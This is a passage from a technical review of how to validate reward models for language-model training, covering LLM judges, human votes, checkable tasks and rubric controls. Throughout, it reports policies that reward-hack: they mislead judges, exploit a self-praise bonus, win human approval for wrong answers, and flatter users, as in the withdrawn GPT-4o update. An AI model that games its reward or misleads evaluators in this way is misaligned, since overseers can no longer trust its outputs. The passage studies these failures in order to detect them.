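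However, the reasoning judges' apparent success came from outputs that misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, Liu and colleagues' Arena-Hard judge. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge won 89.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model, and scored 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2% on the hard prompts. Policies that started from Qwen models did worse on Arena-Hard, so the effect depended on the starting policy.

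GPT-4.1 was not used in training. It also compared responses in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, and Arena-Hard's prompts differed from the training prompts. It still gave high scores to a policy whose outputs were bad, which Liu and colleagues discovered by reading the responses. Agreement between the training judge and held-out judges therefore does not prove that outputs are good, even when results on a second benchmark are consistent with it.

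The imitation stage may help explain why the policy also misled gpt-oss-120b. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning makes a training judge more effective. Another possible reading is that a judge trained to imitate this reasoning also acquires its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to mislead the training judge can also mislead gpt-oss-120b.

CHERRL gives a smaller example. After training on instruction-following prompts, the policy trained with the bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with the bonus scored higher, at 10.5 versus 8.5. The Arena-Hard difference is small and comes from single runs, but a team relying on that benchmark would have chosen the wrong policy.

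### Choosing the judges and the length of the run

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If every pair of judges has the same correlation $\rho$, the usual formula for the effective number of votes among $n$ judges is

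$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges worth two votes correspond to a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of three is worth about 1.6 votes.

A team learns more from judges that can fail in different ways. One held-out judge can apply the training rubric to catch points awarded by mistake, while a judge from another developer compares responses without the rubric. The team should report their verdicts separately, because an average would have hidden the contradiction in the science results of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

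The judge used for the final score should also not be used to choose the reward model, for the same reason that it should not be used to choose the checkpoint.

The check has to last as long as the training run the team plans to use in practice. In CHERRL, the policy began to exploit the bonus at step 68 in one setting and at step 478 in another. Exploitation began earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. A check that ended at step 400 would have missed two of the six cases.

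Comparing early and late responses can reveal changes that scores do not show. Wang and colleagues gave an LLM agent the prompts, rubrics, responses and training scores from the six affected runs, but not the clean rewards or information about the bonus. The agent searched for habits that had become more common and tried to find when each began. Its best version found the problem in all six runs and placed the start an average of 20 steps from the reference. Monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained reward hacking, so these results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

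## Scoring with people, checkable tasks and synthetic ground truth

Held-out LLM judges can share errors with the reward model, so some teams use other ways to evaluate trained policies. They have people judge the outputs, use tasks whose answers a program can check, or treat one strong model's judgments as ground truth, though each method leaves a different error in place.

| Method | What it measures | Cost | Error that remains |
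|---|---|---|---|
| Blind votes | Which response people prefer on a quick reading | Tens of cents per vote | Noise, taste for length and style, mistakes that voters miss |
| Expert grading | Whether a response is correct or meets a professional standard | Dollars and minutes per response | Disagreement between experts, convincing mistakes |
| Checkable tasks | Correctness where a definite answer exists | Computing time | Narrow coverage, weak tests, contamination |
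| Synthetic ground truth | How well a policy satisfies another model | About a cent per comparison | The other model's own mistakes and tastes |

### How many votes a small difference needs

Suppose people compare two policies by blind vote, as on Chatbot Arena, and policy A's true win rate against policy B is 52%. A single vote has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so for 80% power at the 5% significance level a team needs

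$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.5}{0.52 - 0.50}\right)^2 = 4{,}900$$

votes. With 2,400 votes, it would miss the difference about half the time. A true win rate of 55% takes only 784 votes. Frick and colleagues' 12,190 votes, for comparison, came to about 2,000 per model.

Each of the 4,900 votes must pick a winner and come from a separate prompt. If a third of comparisons end in ties, the team needs 7,350 comparisons. Collecting six votes on each of about 800 prompts gives less information, because votes on the same pair of answers tend to agree. If they correlate at 0.2, the 4,900 votes are equivalent to about 2,450 independent ones.

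People also disagree with one another. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, hired 16 crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test, and a single worker agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. If voters pick the better answer with probability $a$, and A's answer is really better on a share $p$ of prompts, A's win rate is

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a - 1)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

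With $p$ = 0.52 and $a$ = 0.66, A wins only 50.64% of votes, and the number of votes needed rises to about 48,000. The crowdworkers cost $242 per model for 805 instructions, or 30 cents a vote. At that price, 4,900 votes cost about $1,500 and 48,000 cost about $14,400.

### Taste for length and style

Collecting more votes does not remove a preference that most voters share. The AlpacaFarm crowdworkers tended to prefer longer answers and lists, as LLM judges do. They rated a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO above ChatGPT: the policy won 55.1% of comparisons against an OpenAI baseline, and ChatGPT won 52.9% against the same baseline. Dubois, Li and colleagues attribute this to their instruction that ChatGPT keep its answers under 1,000 characters. On AlpacaEval, which uses a slightly different LLM judge, ChatGPT scored 89% without that limit, and the PPO policy scored 44%.

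A team can also adjust human votes with the kind of style control Arena-Hard uses, which estimates how people would have voted if both answers had the same style. But the correction treats padding and a useful longer explanation the same way, so it may remove real quality along with the bias. Reporting scores with and without the correction at least shows how much of a lead depends on style.

### Approval without correctness

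Some mistakes are hard for people to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks with known answers. One task was to answer a question about a long story and argue for the answer, and the other was to write a program. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

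Correctness barely changed, but approval rose. So did the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Rise in false positives (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 23.5 |
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 24.1 |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 18.3 |

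A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes that ordinary RLHF caused this. They found that the training code cut the stories from about 5,000 tokens on average to fewer than 500. The remaining text did not contain the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

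Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They used a newer Llama model, let it reason before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retest the other two setups. The original team argues in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* that the limits are realistic, since many developers truncate text and real raters have no time to check long documents.

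The critique weakens the claim that RLHF normally teaches models to mislead. It has less effect on the lesson for validation, because the human judges had access to the story and still approved more answers from a policy that had not improved.

*RLHS* offers more recent evidence from a different task. *RLHS* (2025) trained two versions of Llama 3 8B as shopping assistants, using feedback from a simulated customer. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation, the other from ratings given after the customer had learned more about the outcome. Two hundred people then took part in a study with the assistants:

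| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product met their needs | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share of buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

A blind vote right after the conversation would have found no difference between these policies. In the same shopping setting, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training for immediate satisfaction raised the share of unfounded positive claims about an unknown product feature from 20.9% to 84.5%, as classified by an LLM. If a person can observe an answer's consequences later, a team should wait until then to collect the rating.

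Experts catch more errors than casual voters, but expertise alone isn't enough. Computer science and engineering students judged the programs, and they could write and run their own tests. Their error rate still rose from 31.3% before the model's training to 45.7% after it, and two people's judgments correlated at only 0.63. For the reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers. Giving experts time, source documents and working tools may therefore matter as much as choosing the right experts. At ten minutes per program, 4,900 judgments would take more than 800 hours, so expert grading suits detecting large differences or checking small sets of critical prompts.

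### Checkable tasks

A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or check whether a response stays under 100 words. Confident phrasing and neat layout don't affect these checks, so a policy cannot raise its score by exploiting a preference that the reward model shares with an LLM judge.

The checking program can still reject a correct answer because its format is unusual, or accept faulty code because the tests are too simple. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a programming policy on the two simplest tests, and it sometimes wrote incorrect programs that passed every test its human judges devised.

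Contamination is another risk. Test problems can enter through the policy's pretraining data, as probably happened with MATH-500 and Qwen2.5-Math, or through training prompts that users copied from a benchmark. An LLM used as a reward model may also have memorized the solutions. When two reward models are compared by training the same contaminated policy, the score inflation partly cancels out, but one reward model may elicit more memorized answers than the other.

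The main weakness of checkable tasks is that they cover only part of what a reward model is for. Suppose training with a reward model makes a policy write clearer letters and ask about missing details before giving advice. Users would benefit, but scores on mathematics, code and word limits could stay the same. Scores can also rise without any benefit to users, because a response can meet every formatting constraint and still be useless.

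Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, evaluated a reward model for open-ended prompts mostly on checkable tasks. Their method, FLIP, shows a small language model only the response and asks it to guess the instruction. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction, measured by the F1 score:

$$r = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

$P$ is the share of words in the guess that also appear in the real instruction, and $R$ is the share of words in the real instruction that appear in the guess. If the instruction has 8 words, the guess has 10 and they share 6, then $P$ = 0.6, $R$ = 0.75 and the reward is 0.67. An off-topic response leads to a wrong guess and a low reward.

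They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model with GRPO on 12,000 prompts from real chats. In the comparison runs, the same small Qwen3 models served as ordinary judges, rating each response directly.

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | IFEval | GPQA | Average of five test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 75.4 | 44.9 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as a judge | 24.0% | 78.0 | 42.9 | 63.5 |
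| Qwen3-1.7B with FLIP | 35.5% | 81.3 | 43.1 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B as a judge | 29.9% | 78.2 | 44.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B with FLIP | 38.1% | 78.6 | 46.4 | 64.9 |

The accuracy figures cover four sections of the benchmark, where random guessing scores 25%. IFEval tests constraints such as length and format, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. The other three test sets cover reasoning, mathematics and further constraints.

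FLIP scored higher at both sizes, and shared preferences cannot explain the result. But it led by only 1.1 and 0.8 points, about as much as scores can vary between seeds. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, most of the lead comes from IFEval, and the average lead on the other four test sets is 0.5 points. The judge of that size did no better than guessing on the benchmark, yet training with it still raised the average by 1.2 points. A control run with random rewards would show how much of either gain depended on the reward model.

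These scores also don't show whether the policy's chat answers improved, even though all the training prompts came from chats. Wang, Brahman and colleagues tested FLIP on open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, but only with best-of-N.

### Comparing outputs with what a person wrote

Text that a person has already written can make an open-ended task partly checkable. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) built such a test, Pref-LaMP, from researchers' paper abstracts and titles. It checks whether a reward model scores the author's title above the title of a similar paper. It also measures how close a policy's title is to the author's, using ROUGE-1, which counts shared words.

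They used the reward models to guide the policy's choice of words, without training it. At each step, the method considers the most likely next tokens and picks the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the reward model. The results with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy include:

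| Method | Reward model's accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Win rate over the unguided policy, judged by the same reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.46 | – |
| Global RM | 84.96% | 45.96 | 99.9% |
| LoRE | 65.60% | 45.97 | 73.7% |
| Global RM-v2 | 84.69% | 38.91 | 84.4% |
| Relevant examples of the author's past titles in the prompt | – | 48.90 | – |

Global RM and LoRE differ by almost 20 points in accuracy but produced almost identical results. Global RM-v2 matched Global RM's accuracy but made the titles much worse. The circular test in the last column is misleading, since Global RM scored its own titles higher in 99.9% of cases even though their overlap with the authors' titles rose by only half a point.

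Accuracy may still be useful despite the near-identical scores. Global RM and LoRE were also within 0.03 points of each other with three smaller policies, so guidance may have been too weak to change many words. Training with the same reward models could separate them more. ROUGE-1 also penalizes a good title that uses different words from the author's. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), another benchmark of individual preferences, reports that its scores track best-of-N and PPO results better than those of earlier benchmarks.

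### Synthetic ground truth

An experimenter can instead treat one strong model's scores as the truth, as Gao and colleagues did. Labels are then cheap and consistent, and every response has a known true score. A team can therefore train dozens of reward models, vary one factor at a time and see when overoptimization begins.

The method works well for questions about mechanisms, such as whether more preference data delays overoptimization. But it measures how well a policy satisfies the chosen standard, including the standard's flaws. As with any judge that shares a reward model's errors, a reward model that has learned more of the standard's biases can rank above one that trains a better policy. At worst, a policy learns to mislead the standard, as policies did when gpt-oss-120b was the standard in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

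### What AlpacaFarm checked

AlpacaFarm was an early test of whether results from simulated annotators carry over to people. Dubois, Li and colleagues built 13 simulated annotators from OpenAI models with different prompts. For training, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human inconsistency. They ran each training method twice, once with simulated annotators providing both the preferences and the evaluation, and once with people providing both.

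The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. That figure includes models such as GPT-4 that the researchers had not trained and that differed greatly in quality. Among the six systems they trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, and the rankings differed only in the order of one neighboring pair. With only six systems, however, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.99.

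The check covers the ranking of training methods, such as PPO against best-of-N, when a team repeats the training with human data. It does not cover the ranking of reward models, or the quality of a policy trained on simulated preferences. On that last point, the experiment produced a clear warning:

| Policy | Win rate, simulated votes | Win rate, human votes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 36.7% | 44% |
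| PPO with simulated preferences | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO with preferences from a single GPT-4 prompt | – | 50% |
| PPO with human preferences | – | 55% |

Training on simulated preferences produced a 10-point gain when measured by simulated votes, but no gain when measured by human votes. Without the human votes, a team validating a reward model trained on the simulated labels would have considered it a solid success.

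Agreement with people did not reveal this problem. The simulated evaluators matched the human majority 65% of the time, almost as often as another person did. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often, but training on its more consistent labels produced no overoptimization, while training on human labels did. In that simulation, best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, which contradicted the human results. Consistent synthetic labels can therefore make a reward model look safer to optimize than one trained on human votes. Suitable KL strengths also differed between simulated and human feedback, so a team that switches from one to the other has to retune them.

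### Combining the measures

Synthetic ground truth suits the early stages, when a team has many reward models to compare and needs several seeds for each. Checkable tasks use few enough resources to run on every policy, and they can reveal abilities that a policy lost in training. It is best to save human votes for the few remaining policies and to collect them on new prompts.

A team can also use people to correct an LLM judge. Suppose the judge gives a policy a 60% win rate on 5,000 prompts. On another 500 prompts, the judge gives it 61% and people give it 54%. Subtracting the 7-point difference from 60% leaves 53%. This removes the judge's average bias relative to people, but it saves few human votes unless the judge usually agrees with individual voters. At 70% agreement, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.5 points, worse than the 2.2 points from the 500 human votes alone.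 At 90% agreement, the standard error falls to 1.5 points.

Expert judgment and checkable results can also go into the reward together. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a policy to rewrite search queries. Experts scored about 100 rewrites and explained their scores, and the researchers turned this feedback into a rubric for an LLM judge. The reward combined the rubric score with a graded retrieval score based on whether the search results contained the right answer. Compared with training on all-or-nothing rewards, this improved a measure of how often the right passages appeared in the top three results by up to 6%, and a measure of how high they ranked there by up to 6.7%. These outcomes are checkable, but the reward included a similar retrieval score. Crediting the gain to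 the experts' rubric would require comparing the combined reward with the graded retrieval score alone.

When the measures disagree, the pattern suggests where to look:

| Pattern | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic standard up, people unchanged | The policy learned the standard's tastes | Read the answers on which the standard and people differ |
| People up, correctness unchanged or down | Better writing, or more convincing mistakes | Ask experts without a time limit, or collect ratings after the outcome |
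| People up, checkable tasks unchanged | An improvement outside what the tasks cover, or a change of style | Compare style-controlled and ordinary scores |
| Checkable tasks up, people unchanged | A skill that the voters' prompts rarely need, or contamination | Use newer problems, and ask for votes on prompts that need the skill |

When measures conflict in this way, siding with the majority is a poor way to decide between them. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and later withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the automated evaluations had generally looked good, and a small user trial seemed to show that people liked the model. Some expert testers had said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation tracked flattery specifically. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to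 the reward. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says this weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The user trial and the new reward both relied on users' immediate approval, so the favorable trial was weak evidence against the testers' doubts.

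## Extra controls when the reward model takes written criteria

When a reward model scores answers against a principle or rubric, its scores depend on both the criteria and the model. A policy trained on those scores can improve because the criteria describe good answers better, because the model applies the criteria more faithfully, or because the model generally favors good answers and would have helped without any criteria. An ordinary downstream test measures only the combined result.

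In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical rubrics with GRPO. Early in training, the policy was given parts of the rubric while it wrote its answers. With the full rubrics and Qwen3-32B as the grader, it scored 56.4 on 500 held-out HealthBench prompts. It scored 48.9 with a lighter grader, and 48.1 with Qwen3-32B and a random half of the criteria. The two lower scores are so close that a team that saw only one of them could not tell whether to replace the grader or improve the rubrics.

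### Crossing the criteria with the reward models

Imagine a team that replaces reward model A and a short rubric with reward model B and a detailed rubric. Its policy's score rises from 50 to 62. To find out why, the team also trains policies with the two missing combinations:

| | Short rubric | Detailed rubric | Gain from the detailed rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 50 | 53 | 3 |
| Reward model B | 54 | 62 | 8 |
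| Gain from using B | 4 | 9 | |

The detailed rubric alone adds 3 points and reward model B alone adds 4. If the two gains simply added up, the new combination would score 57. The remaining 5 points are the interaction:

$$I = (Y_{B,\text{detailed}} - Y_{B,\text{short}}) - (Y_{A,\text{detailed}} - Y_{A,\text{short}}) = 8 - 3 = 5$$

Here $Y$ is the trained policy's score. A positive interaction suggests that B makes better use of the detailed criteria than A. If the detailed rubric had added 8 points with both reward models, B's 4-point lead could have come entirely from its general preferences.

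Detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the rubric or the reward model of the same size. With $k$ runs per combination and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ for either average effect and $2\sigma/\sqrt{k}$ for the interaction.

The evaluator has to grade all four policies against the same standard. If it graded each policy with the rubric from that policy's own training, the policy with the easier rubric would have an advantage.

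Changing the rubric can also change the spread of the scores. For example, if a response meets each criterion independently with a probability of 0.5, the share it meets has a standard deviation of 0.25 with 4 criteria and 0.125 with 16. A team training with PPO should therefore put the scores on a common scale first, as it would when comparing reward models.

### Same criteria, different reward models

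A team isolates the reward model by keeping the criteria, starting policy and optimizer fixed. Zhou and colleagues did this with five graders. They also measured how well each grader agreed with experts on 940 criteria, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Grader | Agreement with experts | HealthBench score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 45.3 |
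| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.74 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.74 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.80 | 56.6 |

The weakest grader was the same model as the starting policy, which scored 23.4 before training. Training with this grader produced about two thirds of the gain achieved with the best one, so most of the improvement did not require a stronger grader. Agreement with experts only partly predicted the rest of the gain, since two graders that each had a kappa of 0.74 with experts trained policies that scored 7.7 points apart.

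*QUBRIC* reports a similar plateau. With the same rubrics, a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and Claude Sonnet trained policies of comparable quality. But good criteria cannot always make up for a weak judge. In Liu, Yu and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with non-reasoning judges turned out poorly even when the judges had rubrics.

### Same reward model, different criteria

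Changing the criteria while keeping the reward model fixed shows how much the criteria contribute. *RubricArmor* used rubrics from several generators to train three policies on 2,000 user queries, and its own rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and metric. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a policy trained with rubrics written with access to reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for a policy trained with rubrics written without them.

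Reversed criteria are a stricter test, because a reward model that ignores its criteria will train the same policy whether or not they are reversed. Zhou and colleagues altered their rubrics in several ways and trained a policy with each version, this time without showing the policy any criteria. GPT-4.1 graded the two open-ended tests, and MedQA is a multiple-choice medical exam.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med | MedQA |
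|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 23.4 | 48.0 | 61.8 |
| Original | 52.0 | 56.5 | 62.3 |
| Contradictory criteria added | 46.8 | 56.2 | 62.0 |
| Vague criteria added | 43.7 | 55.6 | 62.1 |
| Half of the criteria removed | 43.2 | 54.8 | 61.9 |
| High and low points swapped | 8.4 | 42.6 | 61.8 |
| Rewards and penalties swapped | 4.3 | 38.2 | 61.2 |

Both reversals pushed the HealthBench score far below the starting point, so the policy clearly learned from the content of the rubrics. The smaller differences are less certain. The paper reports standard deviations of at most 1.3 points, but these may leave out training noise, because it describes the repeats as runs with different seeds in one place and as repeated evaluations in another.

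This experiment reversed the points but left the instructions unchanged. The grader decided only whether a response met each criterion, and a formula then added up the points, so the results don't show whether the grader could follow an instruction to prefer the opposite. To test that in a reward model that reads a whole principle and returns one score, the team has to reverse the text. For example, it could train one policy with "prefer short answers" and another with "prefer long answers", then compare the lengths of their answers.

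A third version of this control gives each prompt the rubric of another prompt, which keeps the number and style of the criteria but makes most of them irrelevant. If the policy still improves, the gain comes from something other than the intended criteria. The team should also swap rubrics between fields, because rubrics within one field often overlap. For example, advice to see a doctor fits many medical questions. The vague and contradictory versions above can't replace this test because they kept the original criteria.

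### Checklists and the no-criteria control

A team can also have the same model judge the responses without any criteria. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues ran both this control and a swap of criteria in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025).

Their method begins with 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct used sample responses of varying quality to list the ways a response could fail, then turned these into a checklist for each instruction. The same model scored each response in a pair from 0 to 100 on every item, and small programs checked items such as required keywords. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by DPO.

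They compared the result with policies trained on the choices of two ordinary reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and ArmoRM:

| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
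| Qwen judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Qwen judge, checklist from the instruction alone | 69.5 | 84.3 | 72.8 | – | – |
| Qwen judge, checklist from sample responses | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Like IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether responses satisfy explicit constraints. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval figures include the corrections for style and length.

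On RewardBench, the checklist scores were less accurate than Skywork in every category where figures were reported for both, including reasoning (88.5% against 98.1%) and safety (71.4% against 93.0%). Training with them still produced a better policy on all three constraint tests. The policy trained with Skywork did better on both general chat tests, so the paper's title holds for following constraints but not for every use.

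The comparison with Skywork changes both the reward model and the criteria, so the three runs with the Qwen judge are more informative. Without a checklist, the policy trained with the judge fell below its starting point on four of the five tests. Checklists written from the instruction alone added 8.2 points on InFoBench, and better checklists added nothing more. On FollowBench, each step added 2.5 points. The checklist runs also used the checking programs, but a run without those programs still reached 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points above the run without a checklist.

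One example suggests why the checklists helped. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points both to a correct Spanish translation and to a garbled mixture of languages. When it scored them on the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled text 0.

Viswanathan and colleagues added the same item to every checklist, requiring a direct response in a suitable tone, because policies in early experiments sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. A run with only that item would have shown how much the instruction-specific items contributed.

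IFEval uses programs to score responses, so preferences shared by the reward model and an LLM judge cannot explain its results. The other four benchmarks rely at least partly on LLM judges, which the paper does not name.

### Measuring the criterion and general quality

As the checklist results show, a team needs more than one outcome measure. One should respond directly to the criterion, and another should score general quality. For example, if the criterion is to ask for missing details, the team can count how often the policy asks about ambiguous requests and how often it asks needlessly about clear ones. A general judge might miss a change in how often the policy asks, or even penalize it.

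The general score can also reveal damage that the criterion's own measure does not detect. When Zhou and colleagues trained a policy only on medical rubrics, its HealthBench score more than doubled, but its IFEval score fell by 3.0 points and its score on a creative-writing test fell by 2.3.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of outcome in *RewardAnything*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B into a reward model of the same name, which reads a principle in ordinary language, reasons about a list of responses, and scores each one from 1 to 5.

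They also built a benchmark, RABench, with 50 principles that RewardAnything had not seen in training. Ten language models wrote responses intended to follow each principle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm looked for an order that at least three of the four supported. Two people checked each ranking, and the researchers kept the 1,002 that both accepted.

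RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of response pairs correctly, close to GPT-4.1's 82.5%. Both scores partly reflect agreement with the labellers, since GPT-4.1 was one of them and RewardAnything's training labels were produced in much the same way as the test labels, but without the human check. A version trained and tested without principles still reached 67.4%, so more than half of RewardAnything's lead over chance didn't require a principle. This is probably because responses that follow a principle well also tend to be better overall.

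Swapping principles on another benchmark, RM-Bench, gave clearer evidence that RewardAnything uses them. The hard part of RM-Bench includes correct but brief answers paired with wrong but detailed ones. RewardAnything chose correctly 82.5% of the time when the principle was to judge correctness alone, and did notably worse when the principle gave length equal importance. Asking for accuracy and detail without saying which mattered more gave worse results than a vague request for good responses, so a badly worded principle can make a capable reward model score poorly.

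The training experiment used one starting policy, Qwen3-8B, and one principle, which was to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives, and avoid refusing safe requests. Yu and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO on 2,000 safety prompts, once with RewardAnything and once with a Skywork reward model. They measured how well each policy followed the principle on XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The policy trained with RewardAnything refused slightly fewer safe prompts than the starting policy and the one trained with Skywork, kept a high refusal rate on unsafe prompts, and gave more constructive refusals. To test general quality, they used GPT-4.1 to compare answers to MT-Bench questions, and it clearly preferred the RewardAnything policy to the other two.

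The experiment shows that a written principle can guide training, but not that RewardAnything follows principles better than another reward model would. Skywork was not built to follow a written principle, so the comparison changed both the criteria and the reward model. RewardAnything also shares a base model with the policy, which may have helped, as it did in Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments. GPT-4.1 helped label RewardAnything's training data and could have favored a policy that learned its preferences.

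Three more runs would separate these explanations: RewardAnything with no principle, RewardAnything with a principle that favors blunt refusals, and the original Qwen3-8B as the reward model with the same principle. The last run would show what RewardAnything's own training added.

### Correct decisions for the wrong reasons

A reward model can also choose the right response without applying the criterion. Lai and colleagues illustrate this with a request for comfort after a bad presentation. The reward model chooses the kinder reply, but its explanation gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. Training with such a reward model could teach a policy to write more lists.

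They measured how often this happened among correct decisions by comparing the reward model's explanation with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences, the explanations didn't match in 59.0% of correct decisions for RRM-32B and 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. These two reward models had nearly equal accuracy, but only the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues then correlated benchmark scores with the average performance of the trained policies on eight tests. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.366 for ordinary accuracy and 0.947 for the share of decisions that were correct for matching reasons.

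These figures come from only seven policies, so the 95% intervals are roughly −0.53 to 0.88 and 0.68 to 0.99. Much of the contrast also depends on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations calculated from the published scores are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for correct decisions with matching reasons. The measure based on reasons still predicts better on all three benchmarks, but by much less. The other six reward models are all Qwen3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, or further-trained versions of them.

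Gemini-3-Pro had several roles in this work:

- It wrote the reference explanations, working from the preference labels on two benchmarks and from human reviewers' comments on HelpSteer3.
- It decided whether each reward model's explanation matched the reference.
- It wrote the explanations used to train the new reward models.
- It was one of the models tested, and its own explanations had the lowest mismatch rate on all three benchmarks.

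The measure therefore partly reflects agreement with Gemini-3-Pro. As a check, people repeated the matching task on 53 decisions by one reward model, and Gemini-3-Pro's verdicts agreed well with theirs (F1 score of 0.90). This supports using Gemini-3-Pro to compare explanations, but it doesn't show that the references it wrote are good.

The final tests could also introduce circularity. Across the six reward models without RRM-32B, the measure based on reasons correlates at 0.84 with the average on three conversation tests, which rely on LLM judges, but at only 0.32 with the average on five tests with checkable answers. Training on chat prompts should affect conversation most, but preferences shared by Gemini-3-Pro and the judges, which the paper does not name, could produce the same pattern.

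An explanation may also fail to describe what caused the decision. Swapping the criteria is a more direct test, because it shows whether the decision itself changes.

### Benchmarks of rubric-following that include training

Benchmarks of rubric-following rarely include a training experiment. RubricEval (2026), for example, tests how accurately 18 judges decide whether a response meets a criterion. *Checking the Checkers* reports that their balanced accuracy on the harder items ranged from about 56% to 85%.

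At least four papers from 2026 pair a static test of rubrics or rubric-based judges with training runs. Two of them, *RubricArmor* and a paper by Yang, Pan and colleagues, test methods for writing rubrics. In both, the rubrics with better static results usually trained better policies.

The other two focus on judges. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both a rubric writer and a judge. Together they averaged 74.8 on judge benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for an earlier system. The paper also uses IFEval and InFoBench to compare policies trained with different reward models. It attributes the higher judge benchmark score to both better rubrics and a more reliable judge, so we couldn't tell from a better policy which of them mattered.

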